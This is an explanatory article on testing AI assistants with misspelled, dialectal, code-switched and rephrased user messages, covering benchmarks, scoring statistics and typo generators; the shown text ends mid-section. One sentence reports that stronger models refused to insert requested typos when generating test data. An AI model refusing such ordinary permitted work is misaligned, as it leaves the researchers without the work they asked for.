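# Testing conversational AI with misspelled, dialectal, mixed-language and rephrased user messages

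## What a perturbation test is

A perturbation test measures whether an AI assistant performs worse when the user words a request differently. Evaluators take a task with a known correct result, change the wording of the user's messages in a way that should leave the request unchanged, run the assistant on both versions and compare the outcomes. The change in wording is called the perturbation, and the two versions form a clean and perturbed pair.

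Suppose a customer of an online shop wants to send back a water bottle and have the money returned to a credit card. The customer could write to the shop's assistant in any of these ways:

| Wording | Message |
|---|---|
| Clean | I'd like to return the water bottle from order W2890441. Please refund it to my credit card. |
| Misspelled | Id like to retrun the watter bottle from order W2890441. Plese refund it to my credti card. |
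| Dialect (Indian English) | I am wanting to return the water bottle from order W2890441. Kindly refund it to my credit card. |
| Code-switched (Spanish and English) | Quiero devolver the water bottle from order W2890441. ¿Me hacen el refund a mi credit card? |
| Rephrased | The water bottle in order W2890441 is going back to you, so please put the money back on my credit card. |

All five messages call for the same action. An assistant that can act on the shop's records does so through a tool call, a structured request to run an outside function. Here the function would process the return of delivered items, and the call must supply the correct values, called arguments, for the order number, the item's code and the payment method.

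A variant must keep the user's goal and every value the task depends on, but its spelling, grammar, word order, language, tone and length may change. *Lost in the Request* (Chen, Dutt and colleagues, 2026), a study of email assistants, states this rule in unusual detail. It holds constant the information or action the user wants, the evidence that supports the answer, all names, numbers and dates, and the expected outcome across a request and all its variants. The misspelled message in the table follows the rule because its order number is unchanged. If one digit were wrong, the message would be about a different order, and an assistant's failure on it would not be evidence of poor tolerance for typos.

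Tests of this kind go back to about 2017. *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (Belinkov and Bisk, 2017) fed misspelled text to translation systems, and *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) added distracting sentences to the passages of a question-answering dataset. The added sentences cut the average F1 score of sixteen published systems, which measures overlap with the correct answer, from 75% to 36%. *Robustness Testing of Language Understanding in Task-Oriented Dialog* (Liu, Takanobu and colleagues, 2020) applied the approach to systems that book trains and hotels, and other researchers have since applied it to chat assistants and tool-using agents.

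### Which changes count

Only one of the five messages contains mistakes. Dialects have their own grammatical rules, and many bilingual people routinely switch languages mid-sentence. Yet benchmarks often list dialect and code-switching with typos as kinds of noise, and most studies use Standard American English as the clean condition, a convention that doesn't make it more correct than other varieties. *Lost in the Request* separates these categories. Its "non-grammatical" condition consists of learner-like slips that aren't characteristic of any speech community, while its dialect conditions apply features that linguists have documented in Indian, Colloquial Singapore, Black South African and Nigerian English. The distinction affects how one should address a failure. A spelling corrector can reasonably undo a typo, but rewriting a Nigerian customer's English to suit the software wrongly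 treats the customer's English as the problem. *Multi-VALUE* (2022), a framework for testing language software across varieties of English, therefore treats poor performance on a dialect as a harm to the people who speak it.

Deliberate attacks also change wording, but an attacker searches for wording that makes the system fail. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) assesses robustness separately and puts jailbreaks, prompts that people write to get past a model's safeguards, under safety. Older work separates the two less clearly. Belinkov and Bisk called their misspellings adversarial examples, although they had not used knowledge of the translation systems' inner workings to choose them. A test with ordinary typos gives a closer estimate of the problems ordinary users face than an attack does, because an attack shows how badly a system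 can do in the worst case.

Vague or contradictory requests are harder to classify as perturbations. If the customer has bought three bottles and writes only "I want to return the bottle", the assistant is right to ask which one. *ToolRobustBench* (2026), a benchmark for tool-calling agents, groups indirect wording with underspecified requests, distracting context and internal conflict. A low score for the whole group could therefore reflect sensitivity to phrasing or missing information that no reader could have supplied. Indirect wording alone can count as a perturbation, provided that someone checks that the message still conveys the request.

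In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, Shim, Song and colleagues (2025) study difficult customers who ask for services that do not exist, wander off the topic, lose patience or send incomplete messages. A customer who wants a window seat from a booking system without seat selection has set a new task. Incomplete messages are closer to the boundary between rewording a task and changing it. "Book train, 2" is a terse way to reserve a train for two people, but a message that breaks off at "I want to res" has lost content. The researchers' software tracks which information has reached the agent and sends the rest later, so the full conversation still contains everything the agent needs.

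### The parts of a test

A test starts from a source task, which evaluators usually take from an existing benchmark because it comes with the correct result. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses 199 single-message tasks from five tool-use benchmarks. Single messages are easy to control because each changed message has exactly one clean counterpart. In a conversation, the assistant's answer to one user turn affects what the user writes next, so the two versions soon differ in more than the change being tested. Evaluators can avoid this by freezing the history. In a set of 50 conversations that Chen and colleagues used, a program rebuilds the conversation from the correct record before each of the assistant's turns, so that errors cannot carry over. This makes the comparison cleaner but hides any damage an early misunderstanding would do later.

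A generator then produces the changed wording. Errors added by a program or a model are called synthetic noise, and errors people made while writing or speaking are called natural noise. Synthetic noise takes little effort to produce, and the clean version of each message is always available because the noise was added to it. Rule-based programs also give the same output every time. Chen and colleagues produced their dialect messages with a rule-based converter from the *Multi-VALUE* project. They masked usernames, addresses, times and event names before the conversion and restored them exactly afterwards.

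For changes of style they used a language model, which can vary its phrasing far more but has its own tendencies. Zhou and colleagues found, for example, that the stronger models they tried tended to correct typos silently or refuse to insert them, so they used an older model, GPT-4o-mini, for the misspelled requests instead.

Natural noise is harder to collect, and it usually has no clean version, because nobody recorded what the writer meant to type.

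The third part is a check that the meaning survived. Chen and colleagues put every variant through several filters. A program confirms that all numbers and protected values are still there. A language model judges whether the variant requests exactly the same information. Another filter checks for the intended style; for dialect, it requires at least two changed features from eWAVE, the Electronic World Atlas of Varieties of English, a database of grammatical features by variety. Two of the researchers also independently labelled 120 of the style variants by hand. They agreed on every variant about whether the intent had survived, but on only 80% about whether the text read like something a person would type, so realism is apparently harder to verify than intent.

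Liu and colleagues had human annotators judge 1,000 messages for each type of change, and the annotators found at least 95% of them reasonable. The speech condition fits the definition of a perturbation less neatly because it could change a message's meaning. In this condition, they converted text to audio and then back to text with speech recognition software, which altered 40.8% of the values in the messages. Some alterations were harmless, as when "13:45" became "thirteen forty five", but others damaged the value, as when "leicester" became "lester". Annotators in this condition judged whether the new text sounded like the original, because asking whether the meaning had survived would have ruled out the errors under study.

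The assistant then receives both versions under the same settings. It may be a plain chat model, a system that searches documents before it answers, or an agent with tools. Models can respond differently to identical input, so a single run of each version can be misleading. Chen and colleagues ran every agent condition three times and averaged the results. Wording can also cause software errors. Zhou and colleagues cite a bug report in which a user's typo ended up in the name of the tool that the model tried to call, and the software crashed because no such tool existed.

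The last part of the test is the scorer. Zhou and colleagues use fixed rules that compare the tool call with the correct one. For questions about an email archive, Chen and colleagues have a language model grade each answer against the correct answer and the email that contains it. For office tasks, they inspect the mailbox and calendar data after the agent has finished, and one wrong argument fails the whole task. This check helps catch omissions, which a grader who reads only the agent's reply can easily miss when the reply is fluent. Chen and colleagues found that agents given indirect or formal requests failed mainly by leaving out required actions.

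### τ-bench and τ²-bench

Researchers have repeatedly used τ-bench to test whole conversations. It is a set of customer-service tasks that Yao, Shinn and colleagues introduced in *τ-bench* (2024), with 115 tasks for a shop and 50 for an airline. The shop and the airline each have a database, a written policy, and tools for reading and changing the records. The shop's database holds 500 customers and 1,000 orders.

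A language model, called the simulated user, plays the customer, so nobody has to recruit people. It follows an instruction that the agent never sees. In one task it plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop can do only one of these things, Davis prefers whichever saves more money, and wants to hear both amounts. The instruction ends with a note on manner: "You are in debt and sad today, but very brief." The instruction states the goal and the manner separately, so an evaluator can rewrite the manner without changing the goal.

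The simulated user opens the conversation. At each step the agent, which has the policy, either replies or calls a tool. The simulated user sees the replies but not the tool calls. When the simulated user ends the conversation, a program compares the database with the one correct end state and searches the agent's messages for any information the customer had to receive. In the Davis task, the only permitted change is to return the bottle with the refund going to the right credit card, and the messages must contain 54.04 and 41.64. The agent scores 1 if both checks pass and 0 otherwise.

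This design suits perturbation tests because the score doesn't depend on how the customer phrases anything. Every task must have a single correct ending, and Yao and colleagues revised the instructions after trial runs until they could find no more ambiguity. An agent can still score 1 even if it breaks the shop's policy, for example by processing the return without asking for confirmation.

The simulated user words its messages differently on every run, even when given the same instruction. Yao and colleagues therefore also report the chance that an agent succeeds on every one of several attempts at the same task. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, solved about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but had only about a 25% chance of solving a task on all eight attempts. Current models do far better, but a perturbation must still lower the score by more than this run-to-run variation before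 researchers can attribute the drop to the wording.

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives the simulated user tools as well. In its new telecom domain, the customer has a mock phone and must, for example, switch off airplane mode when the agent asks. The benchmark checks the resulting state, such as whether the phone has service. The domain's 114 tasks have optional personas, including a customer with little technical knowledge.

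The same researchers measured how often the simulated user itself makes mistakes. They found errors in 40% of cases in the older shop tasks and 16% in telecom, with critical errors in 12% and 6% of all cases respectively. A simulated user that forgets to name its payment method can make a task fail, however it spells. Comparing clean and perturbed runs cancels out these errors only if the simulator makes them equally often in both, and it may well make more when it has to follow a list of typing habits while pursuing a goal. Simulated users may also behave differently from people. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) argues that they are unreliable stand-ins, and *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares them with people on all 165 τ-bench tasks and reports differences in behaviour.

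Sierra, the company that created the benchmark series, has since released *τ³-Bench*, which adds voice calls and searches through company documents. It also corrects wrong expected actions and ambiguities in the older tasks, so scores from before and after the corrections are not directly comparable.

### Collections of real conversations

Evaluators who want natural noise, or real examples on which to base synthetic noise, mostly draw on two public collections. WildChat began as one million conversations with ChatGPT from April 2023 to May 2024; its creators offered free access to people who agreed to share their transcripts. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) notes that it includes ambiguous requests and code-switching. LMSYS-Chat-1M holds one million conversations with 25 models from April to August 2023, in more than 150 languages (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, *LMSYS-Chat-1M*,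 2023). Its creators removed personal information where they could but otherwise left the text as users typed it, including errors. Shim and colleagues took their examples of very short messages from both collections.

Neither collection is a fair sample of the public. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that most of their users were hobbyists and researchers trying out new models. The average conversation in their data has only two turns, so it provides little evidence of how people write over a long exchange. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, compared a later release, WildChat-4.8M, with the conversations of about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. WildChat's users resembled Copilot's most active ones, and much of the later data consisted of near-identical templated prompts, which looked more like automated use than conversation. People who rarely use a chatbot may well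 write to it differently, and their messages are the ones both collections are most likely to lack.

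## Scoring the effect of a perturbation

After an assistant has attempted the clean and perturbed versions of every task, each pair falls into one of four groups: right both times, wrong both times, right only on the clean version (a harmed pair), or right only on the perturbed version (a rescued pair). Most of the usual measures count the pairs in these groups in different ways.

Suppose an agent attempts 200 tasks and completes 160 when the wording is clean. When the wording is misspelled, it fails 20 of those 160 but completes 8 of the 40 it failed before.

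| | Right when perturbed | Wrong when perturbed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right when clean | 140 | 20 (harmed) | 160 |
| Wrong when clean | 8 (rescued) | 32 | 40 |
| Total | 148 | 52 | 200 |

If accuracy falls from 80% on clean messages to 74% on perturbed ones, the accuracy drop, or absolute drop, is 6 percentage points. The relative drop divides this by the clean accuracy, which gives 7.5%. For an agent that starts at 30%, the same 6 points would be a 20% relative drop, so relative drops make weak systems look more fragile.

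The flip rate is the share of tasks whose result changes in either direction, here 28 of 200, or 14%. Some researchers, including Yang, Levy and colleagues in *Compared to What?* (2026), count changed answers instead, so a switch from one wrong option to another is also a flip. Models with similar flip rates can therefore have different accuracy drops. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026), two models each changed about 19.5% of their answers under the same kind of perturbation, but one lost 6 points of accuracy and the other 8.

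The agent gets 140 of 200 tasks, or 70%, right in every wording. This is the most useful figure for judging whether the agent will cope however a customer writes. Adding more wordings can lower this figure but never raise it, so two studies can be compared on it only if they used the same number of wordings.

The accuracy drop hides most of the flips, because each rescued pair cancels a harmed one. In the example, 28 results changed but the average moved by only 12 tasks. Very different tests can produce the same 6-point drop:

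| Harmed | Rescued | Accuracy drop | Flip rate | Right in both wordings | McNemar statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 6 points | 6% | 74% | 12.0 |
| 20 | 8 | 6 points | 14% | 70% | 5.1 |
| 40 | 28 | 6 points | 34% | 60% | 2.1 |

None of these measures can show whether a simulated user resembles a real one. Researchers check that with other tools, such as the expected calibration error between simulated and human users.

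### Testing the pairs that flip

The last column of the table comes from McNemar's test, the standard significance test for paired right-or-wrong results. If the new wording made no difference on average, a pair that flips would be equally likely to go either way. The test checks whether the split between harmed and rescued pairs is too uneven to be plausibly due to chance. It ignores the other 172 pairs because they contain no evidence that either wording is better. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) gives the uncorrected formula as the squared difference between the two counts, divided by their sum. For 20 harmed and 8 rescued pairs, that is 144/28, or about 5.1. This exceeds 3.84, the threshold for the usual 5% significance level, so the drop is statistically significant.

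When few pairs flip, it is safer to calculate the coin-toss probability directly, as *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026) does. In the example, the exact calculation gives about 3.6%, while the formula gives 2.3%.

Ignoring the pairing would lead to a different conclusion. Comparing 80% and 74% as if they came from two separate sets of 200 tasks gives a probability of about 15%. That test has to account for the chance that one set contained harder tasks, which pairing rules out because the tasks are the same.

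Treating ten misspelled versions of one task as ten independent pairs makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Testing ten perturbations on five models also involves fifty comparisons, and two or three of them would probably pass the 5% threshold by chance. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, reports harmed and rescued questions separately and applies Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows.

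### Rerunning the clean input

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so a perturbation test needs a control that runs the clean input a second time and counts the flips. If a second clean run of the 200 tasks changed 20 results, randomness alone could account for most of the 28 flips in the example. Many studies omit this control.

Random flips inflate the flip rate and lower the share of tasks the model gets right in every wording. But they go in both directions about equally often, so on average they don't change the accuracy drop, and McNemar's test already allows for them. The test doesn't allow for something that shifts a whole run, such as a website that changes between Monday's clean run and Tuesday's perturbed one. In *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable* (2026), the average success rate of web agents moved by 0.89 to 2.23 points between identical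 runs, even with random sampling switched off.

The amount of noise depends heavily on the model and the task. Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, ran each prompt five times on four small and mid-sized models, and 42.3% of the prompts produced more than one answer. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) reports that 5.37% of results flipped between two runs of a set of newer models, with no flips for one model and 32 for another.

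Results on tool-calling tasks can vary much less from run to run. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran 150 such tasks ten times on each of three models, with sampling randomness set to its minimum. Only 0.7% to 2.7% of the tasks changed result across the ten runs. When the researchers made trivial changes to the user's message, such as collapsing blank space or adding a generic reminder to use the tools, average accuracy barely changed (80% to 82% for Gemini 3.5 Flash), but different tasks passed.

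They conclude that rewording causes 11 to 58 times as much variation as rerunning. This is considerably overstated, because the ratio divides the spread of individual task results by the spread of average scores, and averages vary much less than individual results. Their appendix also gives the rerun spread for individual tasks, and dividing by that instead gives a ratio of roughly 4 for Llama 3.1 8B, 2 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 1 for Llama 3.3 70B. For Llama 3.3 70B, rewording a message changed individual results about as often as sending the same message again.

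Comparison with reruns of the original prompt can show that wording matters, but not that dialect or misspelling matters more than any other change of wording. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend a second control, a harmless paraphrase that alters the same share of the text. They found that DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers to medical exam questions when they switched the patient's gender, but it also changed 14.1% when they paraphrased a single sentence, so the first figure alone is not good evidence of bias. They also re-examined an earlier study of medical triage, covering 24 combinations of perturbation, question and model. In 14 of them the effect exceeded the noise from resampling the same prompt, but 12 of those 14 effects were no larger than the effect of a matched paraphrase. The paraphrase needs to alter the same share of the text because longer edits change more answers.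 On one triage question, the rate of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% as the share of text paraphrased rose from 5% to 60%. The datasets were small, with 100 patient descriptions in the triage study, so these comparisons could have missed a real but modest effect.

### Brittlebench

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) applied a wide range of perturbations to standard benchmarks. Its main results cover six open-weight models and two commercial ones, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, on six multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, and newer models have since overtaken both commercial models. The table gives accuracy drops in percentage points.

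| Group | Changes | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level | Typos, missing function words, merged or split words, stray spaces | 6.5 | 9.3 |
| Padding | Quotation marks, spaces or blank lines around the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Augmentation | An added persona, emotional phrase or explanation | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Paraphrase | New vocabulary, new sentence structure or free rewording | 0.4 | 5.7 |

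Each figure is the drop from the most damaging change in its group, so a typical change lowers the score less. For Claude Opus 4.5, the worst word-level change was inserting random runs of spaces, which few people would type, while typos lowered its score by 4.3 points. Typos were the worst word-level change for GPT-5. The typo setting was also severe, with a 50% chance of an error in each word. Results differed widely between the benchmarks being averaged, and the 95% interval for GPT-5's word-level drop runs from 4 to 17 points. The largest drop in the main results, about 21 points, came from putting quotation marks around the prompt for Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model.

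A single perturbation changed the ranking of the models in 63% of cases. That figure covers only the six open-weight models and includes swaps between neighbours with nearly equal scores. Rank correlation, where 1 means an identical order, measures how far the order moved. Without worked examples in the prompt, it averaged 0.82 for typos and 0.63 for added blank lines. Swapping two neighbours among six models lowers the correlation by about 0.06, so typos disturbed the order about as much as three such swaps.

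Romanou and colleagues also calculate a brittleness score, which is the share of the variation in a model's right and wrong results that occurs across wordings of the same question rather than between easy and hard questions. The score is about half for most of the open-weight models and above a quarter for the commercial ones. A score of half doesn't mean that half the answers change. For example, the invented agent with a 14% flip rate would score about 20%.

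They ran each prompt only once, so some of the brittleness score and some of the ranking changes must come from random variation between runs. For this reason, they describe the score as an upper bound. The accuracy drops are less affected because random flips between right and wrong answers mostly cancel out.

### Whether the model or the scorer is fragile

A lower score can also mean that the assistant gave a correct answer in a form the scoring program did not recognise. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that this accounts for much of the sensitivity reported in earlier studies. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using twelve prompt templates that varied the instructions and the requested answer format. They then compared traditional scoring methods with a language model that judged whether each response matched the correct answer.

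The traditional way to score ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, is to compare the probabilities that a model assigns to the answer options. Gemma 2's score under this method ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template. The standard deviation across templates was 28 points with this method and half a point with the judge.

In NarrativeQA, models answer questions about stories in short free text. The traditional scorer counts overlapping words, so "Fifty years" gets only half credit when the reference answer is "50 years". When the judge replaced this scorer, the average correlation between model rankings under different templates rose from 0.40 to 0.87 according to the paper's text, though its results table gives 0.59 rather than 0.40. The rankings cover only four models, so swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation by 0.2.

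Better rules can work as well as a judge. On MATH, where the program recognises equivalent mathematical expressions, the correlation was 0.96 with either rules or a judge. A judge also doesn't always make rankings stable. On GPQA Diamond, which contains very hard science questions, Hua and colleagues report a correlation of 0.90 for all seven models, but for the four open-weight models alone, using a judge raised it only from 0.15 to 0.50.

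The study's check with human graders is its most informative part for anyone interested in individual users. The graders marked answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all twelve templates. For 73% of the questions the verdict was the same every time, and the researchers take this as evidence that templates matter little. But although the averages were again stable, the verdict on roughly one question in four changed between right and wrong at least once, even with people doing the marking. On GPQA Diamond, it changed for nearly half the questions.

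Mehta found an extreme case of scorer failure. When the prompt required an answer in JSON, a strict data format, the model Phi-4 usually wrapped its answer in extra formatting marks. The scoring program could read only 2.8% of the answers, and measured accuracy was 0.7%.

*Brittlebench* and *Flaw or Artifact?* conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they mostly test different things. *Brittlebench* changes the question itself, while Hua and colleagues changed only the instructions around it in *Flaw or Artifact?*, so their results are not evidence about typos. The two papers' tests are most similar on paraphrases, and there the results largely agree, since paraphrasing in *Brittlebench* lowered performance little or not at all for every model except GPT-5.

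The objection about scoring does apply to *Brittlebench*, though. Its scoring program reads only the option letter that a model places inside a special tag, and the main results appear to count a missing tag as a wrong answer. In a separate analysis of Claude Opus 4.5, Romanou and colleagues left out every question for which the program could find no answer. Accuracy on clean questions was 92.0%, compared with 78.6% in the main results. Typos, missing function words and extra spaces together lowered accuracy by an average of 2.8 points, compared with 4.3, 4.6 and 6.5 in the main results. The two analyses may weight the benchmarks differently, so unreadable answers may not explain the whole gap, but they probably explain part of it. The 2.8-point drop is hard to blame on the scorer, so it is the better estimate of how much heavy word-level noise lowered this model's accuracy.

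The same analysis compared prompts with and without a request to reason step by step. Reasoning corrected 3,413 wrong answers and made 1,454 correct ones wrong. The McNemar statistic was 788, but accuracy rose by only 2.3 points. With almost 84,000 questions, even a small difference is highly significant, so the statistic does not show how large an effect is. Reasoning reduced the damage from the perturbations only slightly, from 2.8 points to 2.4.

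A model judge also makes errors. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), rewording the judge's instructions changed which of two responses it chose on 2 of 10 questions for GPT-4o-mini and 3 of 10 for GPT-4.1-mini. Checking an answer against a reference is easier than choosing between two responses, and Hua and colleagues' judge agreed almost perfectly with people on multiple-choice questions. It agreed with them less on NarrativeQA, where the human graders also disagreed more with each other.

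Whether an unreadable answer should count as a failure depends on whether a person or a program receives it. A person can see that "fifty years" and "50 years" mean the same thing, so a strict scorer understates how well a chat assistant serves its users. The software an agent calls may reject a malformed request, which is one reason evaluators match tool arguments exactly. Chen, Qian and colleagues therefore count malformed calls separately from well-formed calls with wrong contents. Malformed calls made up 30% of failures for Llama 3.1 8B but less than 1% for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

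## Misspellings and keyboard errors

A program that adds typos to a text lets evaluators set the exact error rate, which they can't do by telling a simulated user to type carelessly. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such program, MulTypo, in enough detail to follow by hand.

### Generating typos

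MulTypo takes a text and a typo rate, and works as follows:

1. It multiplies the rate by the number of words to get the number of typos to make.
2. It draws a word at random, with a probability proportional to the square root of the word's length, because people make more typos in longer words. It skips any word that contains a number, in digits or spelled out.
3. It draws one of four operations: replace a letter with a neighbouring key, insert an extra letter, delete a letter, or swap two adjacent letters.
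4. It draws a position in the word, favouring the middle and the end, where people make more errors.
5. It applies the error, halves that word's weight in later draws, and goes back to step 2 until it has made enough typos.

It swaps two letters only if a touch typist would type them with different hands, since swaps often happen when one hand gets ahead of the other.

The sentence "I'd like to return the water bottle from order W2890441" has ten words, so a rate of 40% gives four typos. On the first draw, "bottle" has about a 13% chance of selection and "to" about 8%. One possible run is:

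| Word | Operation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| return | Swap u (right hand) and r (left hand) | retrun |
| water | Delete e | watr |
| bottle | Replace l with its neighbour k | bottke |
| from | Insert n, the neighbour of m | fromn |

The output is "I'd like to retrun the watr bottke fromn order W2890441". MulTypo would never turn "order" into "oredr", because a typist uses the left hand for both d and e. It leaves the order number unchanged because the number contains digits. It could still misspell a customer's name or a street name, so anyone testing an agent would need to add them to the list of words to skip.

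Without this protection, a typo can change the task. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, allowed typos in any word, including the numbers in the school maths problems of GSM8K. Among problems that four open-weight models had solved in their clean form, 77% of the answers became wrong when swapped characters hit a number, compared with 33% when they hit only other words. But turning 48 into 84 creates a different problem, just as a wrong digit in an order number changes the request.

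A typo can also produce another real word. Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, tested French text with missing apostrophes, missing accents and typos. They ruled out changes such as "d'eux" (of them) to "deux" (two), and did not alter numbers or any word that a question was specifically about.

### Other keyboards and writing systems

Which keys are next to each other depends on the keyboard layout. The letter *a* is next to *s* on an English keyboard but not on a French one. MulTypo, a typo generator, looks up neighbouring keys in a database of layouts for twelve languages, and it divides each keyboard down the middle to decide which hand types which letter. In every language except Arabic, people rated its typos as more natural than ones made without a keyboard map. It doesn't cover Chinese, because most people type Chinese by entering sounds and choosing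 characters from a list.

Japanese typing is similar. Many people enter words in Roman letters, and software called an input method editor (IME) converts them into Japanese characters. One typo before conversion can therefore garble a whole word. Typing "sanka" gives 参加 (participation), but "sanak" can give the meaningless 三亜k. Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, simulated such typos by converting part of a question to Roman letters, adding an error and converting it back. They tested eleven models, with 0.5 to 20 billion parameters, on 384 multiple-choice questions.

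| Condition | Example | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | | 60.9% |
| Swapped letters | "sanka" typed as "sanak" | 56.2% |
| Replaced letter | "noseru" (place on) typed as "nosetu" | 54.2% |
| Wrong word with the same sound | "genzai" converted to "original sin" instead of "currently" | 60.5% |
| English word typed with the IME on | "minecraft" becomes みねcらft | 60.9% |
| Wide letters and digits | "AI" becomes "ＡＩ" | 61.0% |

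The fifth condition, which Mibayashi and Ohshima call "IME conversion", did not lower performance on average. This doesn't mean that IME errors are harmless, because the swapped and replaced letters also went through the conversion, and those two conditions caused nearly all of the drop in performance.

The last three conditions may also have left many questions unchanged, because the program had nothing to convert in a question without English words or digits. On JCommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, four of the eleven models had exactly the same accuracy in all three conditions as on clean text. On the same questions, swapped and replaced letters lowered average accuracy by 11 to 12 points, about twice the overall loss. The replacement condition is probably harsher than ordinary typing, since the program chose any other vowel or consonant rather than a neighbouring key.

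### Error models fitted to human typing

Instead of writing rules, researchers can count the errors people make and reproduce them at the same frequencies. Shah and de Melo (2020), in *Correcting the Autocorrect*, used 39,171 misspelled words from Twitter, each paired with its correct spelling. For every letter *c*, they estimated how often people replace it:

P(substitution | *c*) = number of times people replaced *c* ÷ number of times *c* occurs

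A second set of probabilities determines which letter replaces the original. Suppose people replaced *a* in 12 of 1,000 cases, and typed *s* in 9 of those 12. The program would then replace 1.2% of the *a*'s, using *s* for three-quarters of the replacements. Shah and de Melo estimated similar probabilities for inserted, doubled, missing and swapped letters. The program goes through a text letter by letter, using these probabilities to determine whether to make an error at each one. Multiplying all the error probabilities by the same factor raises the error rate without changing the mix of errors.

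They also imitated autocorrect by running the misspelled text through a spelling checker and keeping its highest-ranked wrong suggestion, which leaves a real word that doesn't fit the sentence.

A perturbation rate means little without its unit, because a "10% typo rate" does much more damage if it counts characters than if it counts words. In their tests, altering 3.75% of the characters put errors in about 16% of the words, and altering 15% put errors in 42% to 48% of the words.

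Fitted models can be much more detailed, but they only describe the kind of typing that produced the data. For *KeySense*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people typing 1,752 words on a tablet with all ten fingers resting on the glass. Their generator has two sources of error. In one, the intended finger lands off-centre, by a distance drawn from a distribution fitted to the recordings for that letter. In the other, a resting finger touches a nearby key at the same moment. The generator makes at most two changes to words of up to six letters and at most four to words of ten letters or more. Li and colleagues balanced easy and hard errors to train a new kind of keyboard, so the output doesn't show how often people make each error. The model also doesn't describe typical phone typing, because few people type on a phone with ten resting fingers.

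The choice of typo generator can matter as much as the typo rate. Zhao and colleagues gave Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model, maths problems from MGSM, a multilingual version of GSM8K, with a 70% typo rate. It solved 38.8% of them with MulTypo's errors, 16.4% with errors taken from Wikipedia's edit history and 12.0% with typos made without a keyboard map. The Wikipedia collection includes some edits that replace a word with one of a different meaning, which may explain part of the difference. MulTypo's effect was the mildest in 12 of 15 comparisons, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as generally falling between the other two.

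### What a typo does to the model's input

Before most language models process text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "young", which is a single token. The misspelling "youneg" becomes two tokens, "you" and "neg", neither of which relates to age. One extra letter therefore changes the tokens the model receives, and the model has to recover the intended word from those pieces and the context.

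A typo also makes the input slightly longer, but length alone does little harm. Zhu and colleagues compared typos with fillers such as "um" and "you know", which add familiar tokens and leave the other words intact. On GSM8K, Qwen3.5-9B scored 84.5% on clean problems and 84.0% with fillers. With one character altered in each of 10% of the words, it scored 70.6% for neighbouring-key errors and 56.9% for swaps.

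Zhu and colleagues also examined attention, which determines how much each earlier token contributes as the model processes the next one. Fragments of misspelled words often received disproportionate attention. To find out whether this caused the errors, they ran four models on misspelled maths problems and restored parts of the computation from the correctly spelled versions. Restoring only the attention pattern made three of the four models significantly worse, because it directed them to tokens that were still wrong. Restoring only the original word content significantly improved one model. Restoring both recovered 45% to 71% of the lost accuracy in three models. Each test used only 100 problems, so the percentages are rough, but the results suggest that ignoring the odd fragments isn't enough to correct for a typo.

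Zhu and colleagues conclude that typos lower scores because they split words, not because they add length, but their most direct test of this is weak. They gave Llama 3.1 8B 500 maths problems and compared typos with harmless padding that added the same number of tokens. The model scored 66.2% with padding, 64.2% with neighbouring-key errors and 68.2% with swapped letters. These differences are small enough to be chance. In the study's main results, the same two kinds of error, at the same rate, lowered the model's GSM8K score by 18 and 28 points, so the size of the loss evidently depends on details of the setup.

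In a broader analysis of 4,160 cases, answers were more likely to go from right to wrong when the typos split more words. But the number of splits is not enough to predict how often a model will fail. When Zhu and colleagues imitated the character errors made by text-scanning software, they split more words than when they swapped letters. Llama 3.3 70B still solved 91% of a sample of 100 maths problems with the scanning errors, compared with 79% with swapped letters and 95% with clean text. Zhu and colleagues suggest that models perform better when the fragments resemble ones from their training data.

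### Typo neurons and attention heads

Tsuji and colleagues looked for the parts of a model that help recover a misspelled word. They gave models a definition, such as "a young swan", and asked for the word it defines, in this case "cygnet". For each model, they kept only the definitions it answered correctly, then inserted a random letter or digit into the most important word of each. The models came from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families and had 1 to 32 billion parameters.

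The researchers also fed in correctly spelled words that they had split artificially, such as "y" and "oung", to separate the effect of the typo from the effect of having more tokens. They scored each neuron, a small computing unit inside the model, by its average activity on misspelled text minus its activity on either the clean or the split text, whichever was higher. They called the top 0.5% "typo neurons".

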